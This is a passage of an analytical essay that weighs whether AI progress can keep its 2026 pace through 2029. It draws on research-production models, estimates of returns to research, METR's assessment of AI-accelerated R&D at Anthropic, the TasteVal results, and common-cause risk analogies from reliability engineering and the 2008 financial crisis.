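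These results are dated, since the data end only months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Since then, the leading developers have largely adopted the same method of training Transformers on text and then improving them with reinforcement learning. The results also measure topics more than methods. A paper on medical scans and another on translation count as different topics even if both use the same kind of network, so the methods may have been less diverse than the measures suggest.

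Much of this agreement results from success, since other groups would be foolish to ignore a method that one group has shown to work. Dasgupta and Maskin quote a history of the transistor which estimates that by the end of 1947 about 25 organisations could have built one just from knowing that it was possible. Rapid copying helps a field make full use of a good method, but leaves it with fewer alternatives if the method reaches a limit.

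Deep learning was itself once a neglected alternative. According to Klinger and colleagues, researchers had introduced many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and powerful graphics chips designed for video games. The few people who kept working on neural networks in the meantime helped the field greatly, but their approach took decades to succeed. The period covered by the proposition ends in 2029, so if current methods stall in 2028, a replacement will have to be nearly ready by then.

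### How much a larger effort helps

Economists describe the link between research effort and progress with the research production equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper on the timing of runaway AI progress, uses a version of it that in simple notation is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*A* is the level of the technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ describes how much researchers working at the same time get in one another's way, mainly by duplicating work. With no duplication, λ would be 1.

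| λ | Speed after research effort doubles | Effort needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 16 times |

With λ = 0.5, doubling research effort raises the speed of software progress by 41 percent. If a halt in compute growth cut that speed in half, laboratories would need four times as much research effort to return to the original speed.

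The value of λ can change over time. It should be higher in a diverse field, because groups that try different methods duplicate less work. But the gains from different discoveries can still overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they tested several improvements together. If several laboratories had each found one of those improvements in the same year, the field would have gained much less than the separate announcements suggested.

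### A ceiling on parallel work

The equation sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds the lack of a limit implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

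He suggests that there is a most that a field can do at once with its current tools. If that amount is *P*, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × min(*R*, *P*)<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where min(*R*, *P*) is the smaller of the two. If today's tools can make use of 10,000 researchers, a million would get no more done than 10,000. Better tools raise *P*. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute at the same time.

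The ceiling has two main causes. The first is that many steps in an experiment must happen in order. Training a model is a long series of calculations, many of which need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only advances such as faster chips make a single experiment shorter. Laboratories also can't skip this process by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible versions.

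The second reason is that researchers, whether people or AI agents, have to coordinate. They must make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and combine their findings. A million researchers who cannot do this will mostly repeat one another's work.

AI agents could speed up research by working faster as well as by being numerous. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks readers to imagine an AI company with a fifth of the usual staff, all working 50 times more slowly. Anyone who expects this company to make far less progress than a normal one with the same compute should also expect a large number of very fast AI researchers to make far more. Faster thinking partly overcomes the limit on gains from adding researchers, but the researchers would still have to wait for their training runs.

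Trammell describes three cases for a future in which AI does all AI research and the number of researchers grows very quickly:

- If *P* grows at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling never matters, and existing forecasts of runaway progress are unaffected.
- If *P* grows more slowly than effort but faster than the technology, progress still runs away, but takes longer to do so.
- If *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

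Models without a ceiling can produce explosive growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI did all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, and growth became explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. According to Trammell, growth models of this kind have so far left out the tools for working in parallel.

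Nobody knows how fast *P* is growing. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. At some team size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or hold one another up, and researchers could measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Keeping the period fixed matters because the easy improvements would run out over a longer one, which would look like a failure of teamwork.

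The ceiling is a much bigger problem for forecasts of runaway progress than for the proposition. A horizon that doubles every seven months is ordinary exponential growth, which is possible in all three cases. Trammell also thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a lack of tools for coordinating them. The ceiling would matter if supporters relied on huge numbers of AI researchers to make up for a stall in compute, since those researchers might not be able to work together productively.

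### Many copies of one researcher

An AI company can add a researcher by starting another copy of a model. The copy needs no training and can immediately share code and notes with the others. Better software also lets the company run more copies on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth for AI labour.

But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. In the earlier example, 20 groups that all used one method had less than a 20 percent chance of success. A thousand AI agents that all chose the same method would be in the same position. They could carry it out in slightly different ways, which would help if the difficulty were in execution, but not if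 the method were wrong.

This may not last. Neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, so Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some idea of how current models behave as researchers. It describes tests on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. In the November round, Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

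If every agent stops at its first idea, a thousand agents will probably produce only a few different ideas. The agents' preference for their own work may be an even bigger problem. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, society gets the benefit of the best result, which assumes that somebody can identify it. A company that used AI agents both to generate a thousand proposals and to judge them could pay for all thousand and then choose a poor one.

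Good judgment is especially valuable if a few ideas matter far more than the rest. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* described most research ideas as mediocre and a small number as having a large effect. Both optimists and sceptics in the interviews often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out.

The lack of variety matters less when a computer can check the result. If the goal is to make a training program run faster, agents can try thousands of changes, time each one and keep those that save time. Large numbers of similar agents should therefore be good at finding small improvements, which add up. They are less likely to find a replacement for the Transformer, because the new design's advantages might not appear in a quick test.

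Scientific publishing is already struggling to absorb the extra output that AI makes possible. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and it limited each person to two submissions a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. ArXiv covers physics and mathematics as well as AI, and frontier companies keep much of their research private, so these figures can't measure duplication in AI research. They do show the coordination problem that Trammell describes, because somebody has to read the papers and decide which are worth building on.

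AI agents could also make separate groups more alike. Twenty laboratories with different staff, training and habits will probably disagree about what to try next. If they all start consulting the same two or three models, their choices may resemble the case with four shared methods more than the case with 20 independent ones.

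## Diminishing returns to research and spending

A field with many independent groups and several promising methods can still slow down if each improvement takes more work than the last. Premise 5 of the argument is that total effort grows fast enough to outrun this rising difficulty. In the research production equation, where *A* is the level of the technology and *R* is research effort, the exponent β describes how quickly the difficulty rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of the technology:

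*g<sub>A</sub>* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

Once the technology is four times as good, the same research effort produces a quarter as much growth if β is 1, and half as much if β is 0.5.

Suppose a laboratory's research staff doubles the efficiency of its software in six months, and the laboratory never hires anyone else. With β = 1, the second doubling takes a year, the third two years and the fourth four years. The four doublings take seven and a half years in total, compared with two years at the original pace.

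To keep the growth rate constant, *R*<sup>λ</sup> must grow exactly as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>. If *g<sub>R</sub>* is the growth rate of research effort, this means that λ × *g<sub>R</sub>* = β × *g<sub>A</sub>*, or

*g<sub>A</sub>* = (λ/β) × *g<sub>R</sub>*

Economists who study AI often write λ/β as *r* and call it the returns to research. It is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. The formula includes the growth of research effort but not its size. A field that stays at a million researchers will gradually slow down, while a field with a thousand can keep a steady pace if it grows by 10 percent every year.

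### Eighteen times as many researchers

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For a range of products and industries, they divided the yearly rate of improvement by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so that pay rises would not be counted as additional researchers.

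The best-known case studied by Bloom and his colleagues is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7 percent a year. They found declines in farming and medicine too. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

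A researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much to the pace of Moore's law as one in 1971, but the pace held for more than forty years because chip companies had good commercial reasons to keep hiring. Critics of the argument can cite the decline in each researcher's contribution as proof that progress gets harder, while supporters can point to the sustained pace. They disagree about whether the effort behind AI can keep growing long enough to sustain rapid progress.

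How much diminishing returns slow progress depends heavily on *r*, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the chip industry, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so *r* was about 5. Chip companies could therefore maintain the pace by increasing research effort by only about 7 percent a year, which an industry with growing sales can afford for decades.

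### How fast AI's inputs are growing

AI software seems to need much faster growth in effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines several estimates and concludes that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at the leading laboratories grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, *r*, is 1.07, so each doubling of staff has come with roughly one doubling of efficiency.

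No laboratory can more than double its staff every year for long. If staff growth fell to 20 percent a year and AI made up for none of the slowdown, then with *r* = 1.07 and λ = 0.5 the yearly efficiency gain would fall from 2.5-fold to about 2-fold after one year and 1.6-fold after three. It would eventually settle at about 1.2-fold. Diminishing returns therefore act slowly, and a hiring slowdown in 2028 would have only part of its effect before the proposition's deadline at the end of 2029.

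Computing power is growing at a similar rate. AI chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, so new capacity doubles every nine months. Better software and chip designs also get more work out of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Spending by the leading companies is rising even faster, and this growth cannot continue. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If that kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $2.5 trillion in three years, well above the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects nine cloud companies combined to spend in 2027.

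The combined total runs into the same problem a little later. TrendForce's forecast implies growth of nearly 60 percent from 2026 to 2027, much slower than the doubling of the year before. The table assumes that growth continues at 60 percent a year. For comparison, it also projects world output, starting from the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about $117 trillion in 2025 and assuming growth of 5 percent a year, including inflation.

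| Year | Spending at 60 percent growth | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2029 | $3.8 trillion | 2.7% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 4.1% |
| 2035 | $64 trillion | 34% |

Spending would exceed world output in 2038. Its growth must slow long before then, but this calculation doesn't show when. The 2029 figure is more than the roughly $2.7 trillion that governments worldwide spent on their armed forces in 2024. Investors could finance it if they expected AI to bring in several trillion dollars a year, far more than the roughly $108 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI together were selling in late 2026.

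The proposition allows for a slowdown, since time horizons need to double only about half as fast as they did in 2026. If progress is proportional to the growth of inputs, as the steady-state formula implies, inputs can also take twice as long to double. For computing power, that means growth of about 58 percent a year instead of 150 percent. Spending that grew by 60 percent a year would be enough even if chips stopped getting cheaper. But the case for the proposition would then depend on investors accepting the table's figures for 2028 and 2029, or on another source of research effort.

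### When AI supplies the effort

Supporters mainly reply that AI can supply the additional research effort. A company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then increases research effort without more hiring or spending.

In the extreme case, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>. Better software therefore speeds up further progress if λ is larger than β, while progress slows if λ is smaller. The threshold is *r* = 1, so the same ratio that gave the steady-state growth rate now determines whether progress accelerates.

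In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary laboratory that starts with one AI researcher. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the laboratory can run two AI researchers, and each later doubling of efficiency doubles their number again.

| | Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes |
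|---|---|---|
| Difficulty triples each time | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Difficulty rises by half each time | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both rows, but in the second row the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the second row implies infinitely many doublings within eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop this process eventually, though perhaps only after a very large improvement.

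Progress can be fast at first even if it is slowing. If AI took over all the research, the first doubling of AI software took one month, and *r* was 0.7, each later doubling would take about 35 percent longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

AI can also raise the growth rate without doing all the research. Suppose *r* is 1 and each 1 percent improvement in software adds half a percent to effective research effort, because AI tools make the staff more productive. Software can then improve twice as fast as it would from hiring alone. This feedback is too weak to make growth accelerate, but it would strongly support the proposition, which requires only steady exponential growth.

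### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* from the past by comparing the growth of a field's research effort with the improvement in its algorithms. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
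| Amount of data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It is a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even one of the more relevant fields might be on either side of the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists a later estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

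Eth and Davidson think these figures miss some of the gains. Counting improvements in training together with improvements in how people use a finished model might double *r*. Counting new abilities might double it again, because the estimates mostly measure savings on things AI could already do. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4.

However, all these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing. Researchers could run more experiments every year and look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before. With a fixed number of chips, they would lose both advantages. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 for that case. The threshold lies inside this range, so the evidence does not show whether automated research would accelerate without more chips.

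### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, most of this debate concerned a future in which AI does all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) presents evidence that AI was already speeding up work at the company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

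METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

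METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, though other factors probably mattered when it began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

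Readers cannot check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors. The redacted material includes the estimates of algorithmic progress needed to calculate *r*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, which are good reasons to take its judgment seriously. But the public evidence consists mainly of benchmark scores, and by itself is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

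In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### How much help researchers must be getting

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have far more than doubled research effort. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates the increase. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

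If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration in effective compute has to come from software. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The growth rates used earlier, fivefold for training compute and tenfold for software, give a figure of 2.7, which fits this estimate.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of labour if the compute for experiments grows as before. A threefold acceleration then needs nine times as much labour. She gets a range of about four to nine times as much after allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

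Diminishing returns increase the figure further. When progress is twice as fast, researchers use up the easy improvements twice as fast. The human staff grows at about the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to grow every month to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is tenfold, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelvefold. Surveys like this are weak evidence, because people may count time saved on work they would otherwise have skipped.

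In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. He argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Tripling the speed of progress therefore requires more than seven times as much labour if compute for experiments stays on its old path, but only three times as much if that compute also triples. When Tadepalli accounts for the growth of research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

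This is compatible with METR's finding, which is about compute used for training rather than for experiments. But it makes the argument depend more on spending. If AI researchers are useful mainly when they have more chips for experiments, they cannot fully make up for the slowdown that has to come in budget growth.

### Better use of experiments

AI could reduce this dependence by getting more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether it does by giving 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, eight research problems such as choosing training data or training a small language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

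Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions and compared the models with the best expert on each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, measured by the compute needed to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months after that.

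The final results improved much more slowly. Scores at the end of the 40 hours, measured from a weak starting solution, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. The newest models reach an expert's result much sooner, but they do not improve on it correspondingly in the time they save. One would expect this if each improvement on these problems is harder than the last.

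Jaffe and Sherburn also used another AI model to check 540 of the submitted solutions for original ideas. It found no component that wasn't already in the research literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts' submissions had nothing new in them, so this test gives no evidence that the models were less inventive than people. It does show that all the measured progress came from tuning, combining and modifying known methods. If that stops producing gains before models learn to find new methods, the trend could slow.

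When the researchers made an older model, Opus 5.0, think at length between experiments, it used its experiments an estimated 38 percent more efficiently, but each attempt cost 53 percent more. The efficiency estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

The tasks in TasteVal are also unusually favourable to AI. Each has a quick, reliable score and runs on one chip. The two models tested were about half as efficient on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method. A laboratory deciding how to use months of computing time has no quick, reliable score. It must also choose which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal does not test.

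### Doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the growth assumptions behind forecasts of runaway progress. Chalmers thought that each gain in intelligence would probably lead to one at least as large in the next generation. Thorstad answers that this is a strong claim about an unprecedented process and needs strong evidence. He cites the findings of Bloom and his colleagues as a reason to expect the gains to shrink. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, so even large improvements in hardware may add little to intelligence.

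Measurements of time horizons partly support Thorstad's objection. At the growth rates used earlier, each doubling of the horizon in 2026 took between two and just over three times as much effective compute, so doubling effective compute less than doubled the horizon. But the horizon still grew exponentially, because effective compute did. Thorstad disputes the claim that progress will accelerate for a long time, and the proposition does not require such acceleration. His objection counts against the proposition only if inputs, including AI's own research, no longer grow quickly.

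The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that building better models becomes more expensive and complicated with each generation, which offsets much of the benefit of AI assistance. According to its accounts, Anthropic was spending as much on compute about every four days by late 2026 as it had in all of 2023. Yet time horizons may have grown faster than spending. The longest measured horizon rose about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while compute spending, at fourfold growth a year, would have risen about tenfold. The starting and ending horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is approximate, but it gives no sign that results have begun to lag behind spending.

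*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether the remaining human work could hold back automated research. It treats the different tasks in research as complements. If AI can perform a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour on those tasks increases total research by at most a factor of

(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With the paper's main value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most about six times as much research, and automating 90 percent allows about 370 times as much. If the tasks were perfect complements, the limits would be only 2 and 10.

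Without more chips or people, progress can therefore accelerate only if AI takes over more of the human tasks, and becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does, quickly enough. Tadepalli estimated how fast AI takes over human tasks from METR's time horizons and a curve fitted to the lengths of METR's tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon, although in October OpenAI's agents completed only 46 percent of the research tasks that take people two to four hours.

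In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of cases. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than everything else combined. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

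An *r* close to 1 weakens forecasts of an explosion but still supports the proposition fairly well. If AI did all the research and *r* was exactly 1, software would keep doubling at regular intervals without more people or chips. If *r* was 0.8, each doubling would take about 19 percent longer than the last, and six doublings would take about 1.6 times as long as at the initial pace. The standard of seven months allows for a slowdown of that size. But these figures apply only once AI can do nearly all of the research, and METR found in October 2026 that AI still needed people for the most important parts. Until then, the pace also depends on budgets and staff, which cannot keep growing as they have.

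## What could slow every line of AI work at once

Growth in budgets and staff has to slow eventually, but rapid progress could survive that if the slowdowns come at different times. Suppose compute, data and algorithms each have a 30 percent chance of stalling before the end of 2029. If the stalls are independent, the chance of all three happening is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent.

Premise 4, that stalls are mostly independent, is persuasive because of small numbers like this one. But chips, training data and researchers all cost money, and much of it comes from the same investors. A financial crash could cut all three budgets in the same month. Such a crash would be a common cause, a single event or condition that makes several lines of work fail or slow together.

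### When the lines share part of their risk

Let *c* be the chance that the common cause occurs, and *s* the chance that a line stalls for reasons of its own. The chance that all three lines stall is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*<sup>3</sup>

If a fifth of each line's 30 percent risk comes from the common cause, *c* is 6 percent. To keep each line's total risk at 30 percent, *s* must be about 25.5 percent, and the formula gives 7.6 percent.

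| Part of each line's risk that comes from the common cause | All three stall | At least one stalls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 66% |
| A fifth | 7.6% | 61% |
| Half | 15.5% | 53% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

Adding more lines of work does little to reduce the risk from a common cause that would stall all of them. If ten lines each have a 30 percent chance of stalling, and those risks are independent, the chance that all ten stall is about six in a million. If half of each line's risk comes from a common cause, the chance is 15 percent, because the common cause alone has that probability.

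The last column shows the opposite effect. If a single stall is enough to end rapid progress, a common cause makes rapid progress more likely, because stalls then tend to happen together, leaving more possible futures with no stall at all. AI probably falls between the two columns, since developers have coped with a shortage of text, but a complete halt in compute growth in 2027 could by itself make the proposition false.

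Reliability engineers use a similar calculation for backup equipment. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, describes the simplest version, in which a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that makes every component in the group fail. Suppose a plant has ten pumps, each with a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If just 1 percent of each pump's failures come from a common cause, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. In March 2011, one tsunami disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan.

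Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks and rating agencies made the expensive mistake of underestimating how likely a common cause was to make many loans default together. Banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on each pool in order of priority, so that the safest claims lost money only after the others were worthless. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates the method with a pool of three bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. The safest claim fails only if all three bonds default, and the riskiest fails if any one does. If defaults are independent, those chances are 0.1 percent and 27.1 percent. If the bonds always default together, both chances are 10 percent, which makes the safest claim a hundred times as likely to fail as it would be with independent defaults.

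The agencies' standard models included a figure for correlation, so they did not assume strict independence. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) put much of the blame on models that failed to account for defaults caused by the state of the whole economy. When house prices fell nearly everywhere in America, defaults rose just as widely. According to Coval and colleagues, 27 of the 30 top-rated claims in one group of Merrill Lynch's 2007 products ended up with "junk" ratings.

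The record of AI research similarly contains hardly any evidence about what happens to work on data and algorithms when money or chips run short. Funding has grown almost without a break since about 2010, so the record shows how the field copes when one method disappoints but money is plentiful.

### How long a stall the proposition can absorb

Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, time horizons would have to double about 5.3 times in the 37 months to the end of 2029. Growth could pause for longer and still reach that level in time if it were faster during the remaining months.

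| Doubling time when progress is not interrupted | Total standstill the proposition can absorb |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | None |

At the 2026 pace, a two-month closure of every AI laboratory would therefore hardly matter. A partial slowdown would make the proposition false only if it were deep or early. A slowdown starting in January 2027 would have to cut the growth rate of horizons by about half for three years, and one starting in January 2028 would have to cut it by about three quarters for two years.

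### Less compute could also mean slower research

A slowdown in compute could spread to algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model of METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute. The efficiency of the algorithms, *A*, follows the research production equation, with compute for experiments, *E*, as the only research input:

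d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *E*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *k* is a constant, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at the rate *g<sub>C</sub>*, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × *g<sub>C</sub>*. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

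*g<sub>Y</sub>* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g<sub>C</sub>*

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Between 2019 and 2025 horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant with two families of downloadable models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and 1 percent more compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 percent. The line flattened a little at the top. The researchers don't consider the test decisive, partly because it covers only two families. If the flattening is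 real, a compute slowdown would cause longer delays than their main forecast predicts.

They also tried adding human researchers to the equation. If compute growth halved and hiring continued, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its computing budget, which imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. In the model, AI then reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

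Time horizons in 2026 did not follow the model. Kinniment and colleagues found that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. If horizons had stayed proportional to compute, growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold a year to about 23-fold. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

The most obvious explanation is that AI had started to do some of the research, a possibility the model leaves out. Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumptions rule out software progress that sustains itself without more compute, and that their forecast would stop applying once such progress began. By late 2026, Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put full automation of AI research less than a year away.

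However, AI researchers need to run experiments too. If Tadepalli is right about Anthropic's research compute, horizons grew faster than training compute partly because compute for experiments was also growing faster, and a shortage of compute for experiments would slow them again. He concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating research compute in particular.

Reinforcement learning may have contributed as well. Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools and that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on, but the earlier data were too sparse for a firm conclusion. If a new training method gave the 2026 pace a one-time boost, progress could slow even if compute kept growing.

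Some algorithms, such as the Transformer, work best at large scale, so algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much.

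If Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule held from now on, halving the growth of compute would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, and progress would fall just short of the proposition's standard. Six more weeks at the present pace before the slowdown would make up the difference. The proposition can therefore still hold if compute growth slows moderately, but probably not if it halts soon and for long. Either would need a cause, such as a shortage of money or parts, or a decision to hold back.

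### If the money ran out

Until recently, big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. *$5.8 trillion pours into AI* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site JRJ, reports that S&P Global Market Intelligence expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to invest $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, up from the $5.3 trillion it expected in August. Analysts now expect the five companies' capital expenditure for the fiscal years 2026 to 2028 to exceed the cash their operations produce. After the autumn's financial results, analysts raised those spending forecasts by $189 billion but the cash forecasts by only $102 billion.

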